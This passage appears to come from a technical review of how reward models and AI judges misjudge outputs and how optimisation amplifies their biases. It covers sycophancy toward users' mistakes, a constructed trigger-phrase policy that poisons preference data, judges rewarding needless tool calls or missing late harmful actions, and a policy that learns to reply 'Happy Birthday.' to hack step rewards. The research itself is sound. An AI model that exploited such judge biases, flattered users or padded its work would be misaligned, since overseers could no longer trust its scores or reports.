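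Selection can only choose from what the policy has drawn. The share of selected outputs with the feature therefore cannot exceed the probability that at least one of the N draws has it:

ceiling = 1 − (1 − p)^N

For p = 5% and N = 16, the ceiling is 56%. To reach 95% with the same p, a developer would need at least 59 draws per prompt, even if the judge always ranked responses with the feature first.

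A small bonus usually leaves the share well below the ceiling, because other differences between outputs also affect their ranks. Suppose the rest of the score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and 5% of outputs have the feature. Best-of-16 selection raises the share to about 7% if the bonus is 0.2 points, and to about 19% if it is 1 point. If the rest of the score is nearly equal across outputs, even a bonus of 0.01 points can bring the share close to the ceiling.

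### A test on agreement with users' mistakes

Shapira and colleagues tested whether the gap in average scores predicts the direction of change, using the factual questions with a user's mistake added. Reward models favoured agreement on a minority of these prompts. The share was similar for all three public reward models they tried, which had about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. It was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" than when the user suggested an answer.

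They then divided the prompts into those where agreeing with the user scored higher on average and those where correcting the user did. For each prompt, they drew N answers from another language model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on the first group and less often on the second.

The same reward model divided the prompts and selected the answers, so this result is close to what the theory guarantees. But the experiment shows that a gap measured on one language model's answers can predict how selection affects another's, even though only the first model had instructions to agree or to correct. Shapira and colleagues did not control for the length or tone of the instructed answers, so part of the gap may reflect style.

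They also compared the second model with a version trained further with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The PPO-trained version agreed with users' mistakes more often. This comparison pools all the prompts, so it does not test whether the gap on a given prompt predicts the direction of change on that prompt.

### When a bias stays rare or reverses

The factor p · (1 − p) in the formula is zero if the reference policy never shows the feature or always does. Shapira and colleagues give the example of a policy that is confident of the facts whatever the user believes. If it never produces answers that agree with a user's mistake, training has no such answers to reweight.

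A very low starting share of answers that agree with the mistake offers less protection than a share of zero. If the share starts at one in 10,000, a δ/β of 4 raises it only to 0.5%, but a δ/β of 12 raises it to 94%. Best-of-16 selection could raise it to 0.16% at most.

A judge can also prevent amplification by scoring correct answers higher, but a higher average is not enough. As β falls, exp(r/β) gives more and more weight to the highest scores, so correct answers must also do well among those scores. Otherwise, a few extreme scores can reverse the direction of change. Shapira and colleagues prove this with an example like the following. Every agreeing answer scores 1, while correcting answers score 0 in 90% of cases and 3 in the other 10%. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.3. If the reference policy agrees half the time, the optimum changes with β as follows.

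| β | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|
| 2 | 55% |
| 1 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 15% |
| 0.33 | 2% |

As optimisation gets stronger, agreement first rises and then falls almost to zero. If the two kinds of answer swap scores, agreement first falls to 45% and then rises, reaching 85% when β is 0.5. In that case, a developer who measured only the average scores, or tried only weak optimisation, would expect training to reduce agreement.

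It is unclear how often a reward model's highest scores and its average scores favour different kinds of answer. Shapira and colleagues plotted one reward model's scores for three randomly chosen prompts and found varying degrees of skew, but three prompts are too few to tell.

### Amplification by a judge that dislikes the feature

The covariance can be positive even if the judge gives no bonus for the feature, because outputs with the feature may be better for some other reason. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, built a policy with this property.

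The researchers started with Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it on two kinds of response to prompts that contained the phrase "can you". Half the responses were accurate and safe and used the word "AI" repeatedly. The other half did not use the word and told the user to do something harmful. Extra training made the model's use of "AI" depend on the phrase. The resulting model used the word in 42.4% of responses to prompts with the phrase and 11.8% of responses to other prompts.

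GPT-4.1 then ranked four of the policy's responses to each of 5,120 prompts. Hahm and colleagues made a preference dataset by pairing the best response (chosen) with the worst (rejected). When two responses differed mainly in whether they used the word, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without it 79.4% of the time. Even so, only the chosen response contained the word in 41.21% of the pairs, while only the rejected response did in 0.12%. When human raters judged responses to 1,000 prompts, the pattern was similar, and the corresponding figures were 36.05% and 1.31%.

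Those comparisons gave the reward model a bias that GPT-4.1 did not have. On new pairs with otherwise similar content, the reward model scored the response with "AI" higher 76.9% of the time, by 0.61 points on average. Hahm and colleagues then optimised the policy in three ways and measured the bias rate, the share of responses that contain "AI".

| Method | Bias rate before | Bias rate after |
|---|---|---|
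| PPO | 0.194 | 1.00 |
| DPO | 0.194 | 1.00 |
| Best-of-16 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

GPT-4.1 also judged that the responses had improved, because the helpful ones were the ones that contained the word. The KL penalty in the PPO run had a β of only 0.001, so a bonus δ of 0.61 points would make δ/β about 600. At the optimum, the penalty would therefore have had almost no effect on the word's use.

Reward models trained on other data did not solve the problem. Hahm and colleagues repeated the best-of-N selection with four public reward models, including the Skywork model that doubled answer length in Li and colleagues' experiment. When two responses had otherwise similar content, all four models usually scored the one without "AI" higher. But among the policy's own responses, they gave higher average scores to those that contained the word.

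| Reward model | Prefers "AI" when content is similar | Policy's responses with "AI": average score | Policy's responses without "AI": average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 24.2% | −6.34 | −37.4 |
| SARM | 13.8% | −0.10 | −0.19 |
| URM | 12.9% | 6.43 | −0.11 |
| QRM | 30.3% | 2.44 | 1.42 |

The bias rate rose with N under all four reward models. When content was similar, the Skywork model scored responses containing the word 4.5 points lower. But among the policy's own responses, those with the word scored 31 points higher on average, because those without it were so bad. The Skywork model was correct to favour helpful responses, but the policy rarely produced one without the word.

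The effect depends on how strongly the word is linked to response quality. In a control experiment, Hahm and colleagues trained a policy whose responses were about equally good with and without the word, and its bias rate did not rise under best-of-N selection. They trained another policy whose responses were only slightly better with the word, and its bias rate rose from 11.0% to 33.2% as N increased from 1 to 16. This weaker link is probably closer to what developers might see in practice, since few ordinary policies give harmful instructions in half their responses.

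Without the extra training that tied the word to the trigger phrase "can you", the policy still used it in about half its responses, whatever the prompt. The table compares the bias rate under best-of-N selection with the ceiling, calculated by assuming the policy is equally likely to use the word on every prompt.

| N | Bias rate | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4% | 45.4% |
| 2 | 65.0% | 70.2% |
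| 4 | 81.6% | 91.1% |
| 8 | 93.6% | 99.2% |
| 16 | 97.2% | nearly 100% |

The reward model chose the word almost every time it was available. Hahm and colleagues found the same effect with other habits. They built policies whose better responses promoted Tesla, Coca-Cola or Nike, spread sexist, populist or militarist propaganda, or pursued goals such as keeping the AI system running. Best-of-N selection made all nine habits they tested more common.

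They conclude that amplification requires a link between bias and quality, but another of their experiments shows that the policy itself does not need this link if the reward model has already learned the bias. They used PPO to train two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, whose use of "AI" was not linked to quality, against reward models fitted to the biased comparisons. At the point in training where GPT-4.1 rated the responses best, the bias rate had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% in the Qwen model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the Llama model. These increases are much smaller than in the policy built so that the word accompanied better responses, where the reward model also favoured it.

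A small share of biased comparisons was enough to affect the reward model. When 5% of the pairs in an ordinary preference dataset had the word only in the chosen response, best-of-N selection amplified the word about as much as it did with the original biased dataset.

Hahm and colleagues constructed every policy that had the link, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces a link as strong. The lists and bold text in preferred answers suggest that weaker links between surface features and quality do exist. If a policy's better answers also tend to contain more lists, selecting for quality would make lists more common even if they had no effect on the judge's scores.

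### Goblins in ChatGPT

The more familiar kind of amplification, in which the judge itself has the bias, has occurred in a commercial product. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the habit to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, this reward tended to be higher for outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins than for other outputs on the same task. OpenAI does not give the size of the bonus in points, so the case cannot be used to check the odds formula.

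The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's responses. Its instructions asked for playful language, which explains part of the difference. But during training, mentions rose almost as much, proportionally, in samples without those instructions as in samples with them, even though the reward applied only with them.

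The formula for the optimum does not predict this spread, because it treats each prompt separately. If training does not reward creatures on ordinary prompts, the formula gives no reason to expect more of them there. But a real policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so a habit that training rewards in one setting can appear in others where no judge has favoured it.

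## What reward models get wrong when they judge agents

A judge scoring an agent has to follow a record of work during which the task may change, rather than read one question and one reply. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a hotel in Lyon for under €150 a night, then lowers the limit to €100 after seeing the first suggestions. A €140 hotel is a good choice at the start of the record but a bad one by the end. The judge also has to check the agent's claims against the results its tools returned. If the agent reports a price of €95, that price should appear in the search results. Finally, the judge has to decide how much one bad step matters. An agent might take ten useful steps and then send the user's passport number to the hotel without permission, and its average score over the eleven steps would still be high.

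Wang and colleagues wrote explicit instructions for scoring such cases from 1 to 5. An agent that attributes a fact to a tool scores 1 if the tool's output doesn't contain that fact, even if the agent did everything else well. One or two redundant tool calls in otherwise correct work lower the score by only one point. When the agent should refuse a request, the worst moment in the trajectory determines the score, so an agent that refuses only after making progress towards the harm scores 2.

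### Lack of skill and consistent leanings

Researchers usually test a judge by counting how often it picks the better of two trajectories. Imagine two judges that both do so 70% of the time. One makes its mistakes at random. The other is wrong on exactly the 30% of test pairs where the worse trajectory contains more tool calls.

The two judges have the same accuracy, but an agent would learn to add tool calls only from the second judge's verdicts. To find a bias that a policy could exploit, a researcher has to know what the wrongly preferred trajectories have in common.

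### How Plan-RewardBench works

In April 2026 Wang and colleagues released Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of trajectories. Both trajectories in a pair attempt the same task with the same tools, and the judge has to pick the better one. The pairs cover complex planning (484), recovery from tool errors (361), tasks for which the available tools are irrelevant or insufficient (275) and requests that the agent should refuse (51).

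Seventy percent of the trajectories are ordinary attempts by several language models. Wang and colleagues made the rest by deliberately damaging trajectories, either with fixed rules or with small edits to the agent's text that left the tool calls and their results unchanged. These small edits produce trajectories that are nearly correct and read as smoothly as the originals.

A panel of language models labelled the data by giving each trajectory three scores, and Wang and colleagues used the median. If the scores differed by two points or more, or the panel disagreed about a serious fault, the trajectory was reviewed again and discarded if the verdict was still unclear. A separate, direct comparison of the two trajectories in each pair then had to confirm the preference.

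Two people also judged 291 of the pairs independently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's κ (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.71 for planning, 0.75 for error recovery, 0.81 for irrelevant tools and 0.86 for refusals. If each person picked either side equally often, a κ of 0.71 means they agreed on about 86% of the planning pairs. This is evidence that most pairs have a clear answer. It doesn't measure how often the two people agreed with the panel, because κ here compares them only with each other.

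The design also keeps judges from succeeding on length or formatting alone. In the hardest planning pairs, the preferred trajectories average 6,523 tokens and the rejected ones 6,554. This makes accuracy a cleaner measure of skill, but it also hides a bias towards length, because a judge that always picked the longer trajectory would score close to 50%, the same as one that guessed. But in the refusal pairs, the preferred trajectories average 1,219 tokens and the rejected ones 2,233, so a judge biased towards length would do badly on them.

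### Accuracy on whole trajectories

Wang and colleagues tested 21 judges from three families. Scalar reward models score each candidate separately. Generative reward models are trained to compare two candidates and write a critique before choosing one. General language models do the same with only a prompt. The team ran both kinds of pairwise judge on each pair in both orders.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for a selection of them. The average covers seven subsets, four of which are planning tasks.

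| Judge | Family | Average | Hard multi-turn planning | Error recovery | Refusal | Irrelevant tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | Prompted | 69.96 | 68.77 | 73.75 | 55.88 | 63.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Prompted | 69.57 | 61.58 | 66.76 | 75.00 | 60.00 |
| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 69.21 | 65.03 | 69.78 | 58.53 | 66.91 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Prompted | 69.07 | 47.53 | 67.31 | 78.43 | 75.55 |
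| GPT-5 | Prompted | 68.54 | 45.82 | 69.39 | 84.80 | 69.73 |
| RRM-32B | Generative | 66.45 | 62.10 | 67.15 | 60.30 | 61.15 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 65.88 | 61.44 | 65.10 | 53.92 | 64.91 |

Qwen-Plus has the highest average of the 21 models, at just under 70%. The best scalar model is less than a point behind, so the type of model matters less than one might expect. Scores vary much more between tasks. GPT-5 is the best at judging refusals but one of the worst at judging hard multi-turn planning. The six scalar models all scored between 49% and 59% on refusals. A bias towards length could explain this, but so could an inability to recognise a good refusal.

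GPT-5 scored 45.82% on hard planning, which is below chance, but the subset has only 73 pairs, and a judge that guessed could easily score anywhere between 40% and 60%. The result is evidence that GPT-5 couldn't tell these trajectories apart in the way the labels required, not that it consistently prefers the worse plan. The labels may also be flawed, since a Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters scored 60.21% on the same pairs, and it would be surprising if it were the better judge of plans.

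Judging was harder when trajectories had more tokens, but grouping them by number of turns gives a different pattern. Accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply beyond 32,000, where several judges fell below chance. The drop was steeper for pairwise judges than for pointwise ones, probably because pairwise judges have to read both trajectories. Few pairs can be longer than 32,000 tokens, since the longest single trajectory has 29,622.

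| Turns | General language models | Scalar reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

Here the general language models maintain their accuracy on the longest trajectories, while the scalar models fall almost to chance (50%). The shortest trajectories are hard for both, probably because many of them come from the tasks with irrelevant tools, which average 2.2 turns. The scalar models' near-chance accuracy on long trajectories suggests that their scores barely reflect what happened, and such errors mostly add noise.

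A judge with this much noise can still be useful. Wang and colleagues had an agent produce four trajectories for each task in BFCL v4, a benchmark of tool use, and let different judges pick one. Random picks scored 49.32 and picks by Qwen-Plus scored 55.14, while perfect picks would have scored 61.47. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which averaged 50.67% on Plan-RewardBench, did no better than random. The weak judges missed the possible gain but didn't make the agent worse. However, choosing the best of four is very light optimisation, with a departure from the reference policy of only 0.6, so a bias would have had little chance to grow.

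### Biases particular to agents

Wang and colleagues also read the judges' mistakes and found patterns that can arise only when the output being judged is a whole task. They don't report how often each pattern occurs, so the examples below are better evidence that these biases exist than of how strong they are.

Reward models often favour agents that make needless tool calls. Suppose a user asks what "per capita" means. One agent explains it straight away, and another runs a web search before giving the same explanation. Reward models tend to score the second agent higher, even though the search added nothing.

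They can also mistake a blind retry for a recovery. If a weather tool rejects a request because the date is in the wrong format, the agent should correct the date. Resending the same request achieves nothing. Judges tend to credit the agent for trying again without checking whether the new attempt could have worked.

When a user changes the request midway, weaker judges may still reward the original plan. In the Lyon example, such a judge would prefer the agent that books the €140 hotel to one that starts a new search but completes less. It would give credit for the completed booking even though the user no longer wants it.

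Judges often fail to penalise a violation at the end of a conversation, which the agent's earlier helpfulness can hide. For example, an agent might spend ten turns helping a user set up an office mail server, then comply when the user asks for a way to read a colleague's private messages. Wang and colleagues saw a related error when judges compared refusals. The judges preferred an agent that declined because it lacked the tools to one that declined because the request was harmful. An agent that learned to refuse for lack of tools would have no reason to refuse once it had them.

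All of these are leanings, since each favours a recognisable behaviour, but a policy could exploit some more easily than others. An agent can add a search to almost any task, so a bonus for tool calls could affect nearly everything it does. It can gain from retries only when a tool fails, and from finishing an outdated plan only when the user has changed the request. The bias about late violations instead removes a penalty, which leaves the agent free to do whatever else raises the score.

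*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) proposes a direct test for length bias. The test appends redundant repeated steps to a correct trajectory and has the judge choose between the original and the padded version, once in each order. The two versions are otherwise identical, so a judge that usually picks the padded one is clearly biased towards length.

KC reports no results for trajectories. A version of the test for ordinary text used one small judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and ten reference answers per language. The judge preferred answers padded with repeated sentences in 7.5% of comparisons in English and 25% in Hindi. Both rates are well below half, so the judge usually didn't favour the padded answer. The higher rate in Hindi seems to reflect poorer comprehension of Hindi more than a preference for length.

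A judge may also give the wrong verdict even when it is able to reach the right one. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, found that judges with their own tools could confirm an agent's result and then defer to a different verdict that someone else had already stated. Because these judges had the evidence they needed, their error is a bias that more tools would not necessarily remove.

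### Agreement with experts on web tasks

Language models supplied the labels in Plan-RewardBench, whereas *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) used human experts. Four agents attempted tasks in a web browser, such as buying a product or updating a work schedule, and six experts labelled the 1,302 trajectories. A second expert also labelled a subset of them, and agreed with the first 89.3% of the time about whether the agent had succeeded.

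Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges based on language models. GPT-4o had the highest precision: 69.8% of the trajectories it marked successful really were. It recognised 83.1% of the real successes, so for every 100 real successes, it would approve about 83 of them along with about 36 failures.

The success rates on WebArena, one of the five benchmarks the tasks came from, suggest that those errors lean towards approval rather than being random.

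| Agent | Success rate according to experts | Success rate according to GPT-4o | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 9.0 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 5.2 |

These rates and the judge's 70.2% precision on WebArena imply that it approved about 24% of the failed trajectories and rejected about 11% of the successful ones. The same judge isn't always lenient, since it underestimated two of the four agents on WorkArena++, a benchmark of office tasks.

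The distortion also differed between agents. Qwen2.5-VL gained more than twice as much as any other agent, enough to overtake GPT-4o. The exact differences are uncertain because there were at most 100 tasks per agent.

Some mistakes came from overlooked details. In one task, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent found the right cereal but stopped before paying, and the judge recorded a purchase. Lù and colleagues also found that judges can be biased towards trusting an agent's account of its work over the record of its actions. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) argues that evaluators should therefore grade signals recorded in external systems and ignore the agent's narration.

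Judges were much worse at spotting unintended side effects. A judge based on GPT-4o mini was right in only about 7% of the cases it flagged, with the exact figure depending on how much of the web page it saw. The judge lacked the skill to detect side effects reliably, so a penalty based on its warnings would mostly punish agents that had caused none.

The fixed rules that web benchmarks normally use often reject successful attempts. Their precision was 83.8%, higher than that of any of the language models, but they accepted only 55.9% of real successes. For a question about the national park nearest to Maine's largest city, the rule accepts "Acadia National Park" but rejects a full sentence containing the same name. A policy trained on this rule would learn to give bare answers.

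### Newer judges

Many of these judges have successors. OpenAI has released GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 since GPT-5, Google has followed Gemini 3 with Gemini 3.1, and Alibaba has followed Qwen3 with Qwen 3.5 and 3.6. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which AgentRewardBench tested, are older still. These models' low scores on hard planning or web tasks therefore don't establish the limit of what judges can do.

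*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested several of the newer models as judges of long computer tasks. People recorded themselves carrying out pairs of tasks whose instructions differed in one important requirement. The judge then saw each recording either with its own instruction, which made it a success, or with the other task's instruction, which made it a failure. In one failure, the instruction specified a logo with a triangle, but the recording showed a pentagon. The rest of the 115 steps, including the recolouring and the export, matched the instruction.

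Such failures look like finished work. When Qwen 3.6 27B was given the recordings without any instruction, it classified 98.9% of them as successful. The table covers the harder part of the benchmark, 528 items that three other models had often got wrong. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two columns before it. A judge with tools can search the record and open screenshots selectively, while a judge without them receives the whole record at once.

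| Judge | Accepts successes | Rejects failures | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.5, without tools | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, without tools | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, without tools | 70.0% | 84.7% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with tools | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, with tools | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% |

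GPT-5.5 with tools had the best result, 80.9%. GPT-5.5 did better with tools and Qwen 3.6 27B did worse, but the software around the models also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching the record.

Without tools, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemini 3.1 Pro have almost the same balanced accuracy, but Qwen is lenient and Gemini is strict. Leniency could teach an agent a bad habit if failures that share a feature are approved more often than other failures. If Qwen accepted failures at random, succeeding would still be the better strategy, because a success would be approved 94% of the time and a failure 39% of the time.

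Side effects may be such a feature. In one recording, the work in Trello and Slack looked complete, but a message went to an all-staff channel instead of the correct destination. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the recording and GPT-5.5 rejected it. Across the whole benchmark, the main judges identified harmful side effects less often than any other type of failure. But a judge got credit only if it rejected the recording and named the right type of failure, so some of the misses may be correct rejections with the wrong label. And because people made the recordings, the benchmark can't test for biases about typical agent behaviour such as blind retries.

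If judges' errors were independent noise, combining several judges would reduce them, as combining labelers did for Stiennon and colleagues. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested this on tool calls that five language models wrote in response to user requests. A fixed program compared the calls with a known correct sequence, and six judges scored the same calls. On the hardest requests, when the judges couldn't see the correct sequence, each judge's agreement with the program averaged between 78% and 80% over the five models. Combining all six judges gave 79.5%, about the same as the best single judge, so the judges evidently make many of the same mistakes.

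The prompt caused part of the shared error by telling judges to give full marks by default. When Verma and colleagues changed the default to half marks, agreement rose by 4 to 6 points for the two weakest models, whose calls contained the most errors to overlook. It rose by at most one point for the three stronger models, where the shared error more likely arose because the requests were too vague for any judge to reconstruct the right sequence. Verma and colleagues did not train a policy on these scores, so it is unknown whether one would learn to exploit the shared mistakes.

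Better judges don't help developers who keep using older ones. *Choosing Before Acting* (October 2026) still uses GPT-4o to decide whether agents completed their tasks. *ParaAgent* (2026) trains an agent with rewards from Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, which averaged 69.54% on Plan-RewardBench and 59.82% on the pairs with irrelevant tools. The researchers compared this judge with human labels on 100 reference trajectories, and it agreed on 81% to 89% of them, depending on the quality being judged. This comparison does not cover trajectories the agent produces after training.

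## How a bias adds up over the steps of one task

If a judge scores extra tool calls too highly, the error affects at most one or two calls when a chatbot answers in a single message, but an agent may make dozens of calls in one task. If the judge scores every step and the training algorithm adds up the scores, the total includes the same small error many times.

### Bias overtakes noise

Suppose a judge scores each of T steps b points too high and also makes an independent random error with standard deviation s at each step. The biases all have the same sign, so they add up to bT. The random errors partly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of only s√T. If b is 0.02 and s is 0.2, the standard deviation of the total random error is ten times the total bias after one step, equal to it after 100 steps, and smaller after that. The last column of the table gives the chance that a trajectory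 with the favoured feature at every step outscores an equally good one without it.

| Steps | Total bias | Typical noise | Trajectory with the feature wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 53% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 59% |
| 100 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 76% |
| 400 | 8.00 | 4.00 | 92% |

A researcher who tested this judge on single steps would need over a thousand comparisons to tell 53% from chance.

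These figures are calculated rather than measured, and the assumptions behind them can fail. A judge that misreads the task at the start may repeat the mistake at every step, in which case its noise grows in proportion to T, as the bias does. Many training algorithms also discount later rewards. If each step counts for 10% less than the one before, the total bias cannot exceed 0.2, while the noise levels off at 0.46. Many agent tasks are also short. The test trajectories of Wang and colleagues average 10.6 turns, and at that length the noise is still three times the bias.

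Repeated bonuses can also add up to as much as the reward for finishing the task. If each needless tool call earns 0.02 and finishing earns 1, an agent that makes 50 needless calls and then fails scores the same as one that finishes without any. An agent that makes the 50 calls and then finishes scores 2, so even when agents still finish the task, the bonus encourages them to delay it.

A KL penalty can fail to limit the delay if the reference policy often makes needless calls. Suppose the reference policy makes another needless call with probability q each time it could move on. Under the exponential reweighting described earlier, with β at 0.05, each needless call multiplies the trajectory's weight by 1.49. If q is 50%, the average rises from 1 needless call per task to 2.9. If q is 60%, it rises from 1.5 to 8.5. If q is above 67%, each additional call increases the trajectory's weight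 by a larger factor than it reduces its probability, so only a limit on the number of steps stops the calls.

Adding up scores can even mislead when the judge ranks every pair of single steps correctly. Suppose finishing is worth 1 and a minor useful step 0.1, but the judge gives them 0.7 and 0.3. Three minor steps then outscore finishing, by 0.9 to 0.7. (In a theoretical study of human misperception, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, prove a related result: a distortion that leaves the best single choice unchanged can change the best two-step plan.)

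### Bonuses that cancel and bonuses that do not

Some step bonuses do no harm however many steps there are. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified them. The developer assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to every state the task can be in, and gives the agent a bonus for moving from state s to state s′:

bonus = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, 1 if later rewards count in full. With γ at 1, each state's potential enters the total once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. Everything cancels except the potentials of the first and last states. If the potential is zero whenever a task ends, the bonuses add up to −Φ(start) for every trajectory, so they can't change which one is best.

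In the hotel example, a developer might set the potential to 0 until the record contains a room price and to 0.3 after that. An agent that looks up the price gains 0.3 straight away and loses it when the task ends. Looking up the price a second time earns nothing, because the state hasn't changed. The early bonus can make learning faster, but the final totals depend only on how well each agent did the job.

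Ng and colleagues also proved that this form is necessary. Any other added reward may change the best policy in some task, unless the developer knows more about the task. They traced several well-known failures of step bonuses to rewards that lacked this form.

*HarnessMDP* (2026) proves a version of this result for language-model agents with a fixed maximum number of steps. The bonuses lower every policy's expected total reward by the same constant, so the result still holds when a KL penalty is added to the objective. The paper's experiments set all potentials to zero and reward only the quality of the final result.

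A bonus for a kind of action adds up when an agent repeats the action. If each search earns 0.02 points, an agent can search, discard the results and be back where it started with 0.02 more points, then do the same again. Potential-based bonuses add up to zero around any such loop. A developer could correct for the search bonus by deducting 0.02 per search at the end of the task, but a judge's bias has no such deduction.

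*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) distinguishes repeated bonuses from a single bonus for reaching a milestone. Repeated bonuses can favour longer trajectories or a delayed ending. A single bonus cannot accumulate, but it can still change which of two trajectories scores higher.

### Adding step scores or taking the lowest

A developer who trains with a process reward model has to decide how to combine the step scores. The usual method in reinforcement learning credits each step with its own score plus all later ones. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compared this with giving each step the lowest score from that step onwards.

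In one example from training, a model attempted a problem about complex numbers in nine steps, three of planning and six of solution, and got it wrong. The step scores added up to 2.54, so training would have made the opening step more likely. The three planning steps all received positive credit, while the six solution steps all received negative credit, including the first solution step, which scored 0.90 but came before several low scores. A policy trained on many such examples can learn to plan without ever solving anything. When credit was based on the lowest score instead of the sum, every step received negative credit, and the first wrong step received the most.

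The difference arises because extra steps can raise the sum of the step scores but not the minimum. If planning steps score about 0.9, two of them add about 1.8 to the sum, which more than makes up for a wrong step at −0.7.

Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked individual steps of mathematical solutions as right or wrong. They then used the reward model to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had averaged 39.5 on five mathematics benchmarks. When they summed the scores of a solution's steps, training collapsed at step 25, and the average had fallen to around 30 by step 80. When they used the lowest step score instead, training stayed stable for over 200 steps, and the best saved version averaged 49.3. Training only on whether final answers were correct reached an average of 48.3.

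Using the minimum only delayed the problem. At about training step 270, the share of correct answers fell sharply while the reward model's scores kept rising. The policy had learned to reply with "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or with nothing at all. The process reward model scored each step without information about whether another would follow, and it gave these empty steps high scores. Because the error is in the scoring of a single step, changing how the scores are combined cannot remove it.

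A separate failure came from how the algorithm computed its baseline, the average it subtracts from each response's reward. One version penalised responses with more steps, so the policy learned to put everything into one enormous step.

Cheng and colleagues found that when a tenth of the problems came with known answers, the policy avoided the collapse at step 270 and its best average rose to 53.3. Nearly all of the gain came from one benchmark, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5. The average on the other four rose only from 45.4 to 46.0. Checking answers against known ones did not always prevent collapse. In a run on another model with the process rewards doubled, the policy began to produce long, repetitive answers that the checker accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five steps.

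Taking the minimum also slightly favours short trajectories, because the more noisy scores a trajectory has, the lower the lowest of them tends to be. If every step is equally good and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, the lowest of 10 scores falls 0.31 below the true value on average, and the lowest of 100 falls 0.50 below.

### Wrong steps that score as right

A process reward model can reject a correct step (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error on PRMBench, a benchmark of reasoning steps, and proposed a training method called PRISM to reduce false positives.

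| Judge | Accepts right steps | Rejects wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B after PRISM | 87.3% | 52.9% |

Qwen-PRM-7B accepts 69.3% of wrong steps. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this partly to the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the complete solutions are, because one wrong step makes the whole solution wrong. A model trained to label individual steps is therefore trained mostly on correct ones. GenPRM-7B has the opposite bias and rejects nearly half of the correct steps.

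PRISM instead trains the judge on pairs of next steps, one right and one wrong, that follow the same beginning. It uses the same Bradley-Terry loss that is used for whole answers. Agrawal and colleagues got more wrong steps without new labels by taking later steps from the same solution. For example, the final root of an equation may be correct, but writing it down before simplifying the equation is the wrong next step. They also ordered the pairs from easy to hard.

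This cut the false-positive rate from 69.3% to 47.1%, while the false-negative rate rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. The judge's overall PRMBench score rose from 65.5 to 68.0, so it did more than become stricter. Training on single labels with the enlarged data cut the false-positive rate only to 67.0%, which suggests that the comparisons mattered as well as the data.

To explain why false positives do more damage, Agrawal and colleagues analyse best-of-N with a judge that only accepts or rejects. If a share p of the policy's answers are right and the judge accepts all of them plus a share α of the wrong ones, the accuracy of the selected answer approaches

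p / (p + (1 − p) · α)

as N grows. With p at 30% and α at 10%, this ceiling is 81%, and more draws can't lift it. If the judge instead accepts no wrong answers but rejects half of the right ones, accuracy is 93% at N = 16 and keeps rising towards 100%.

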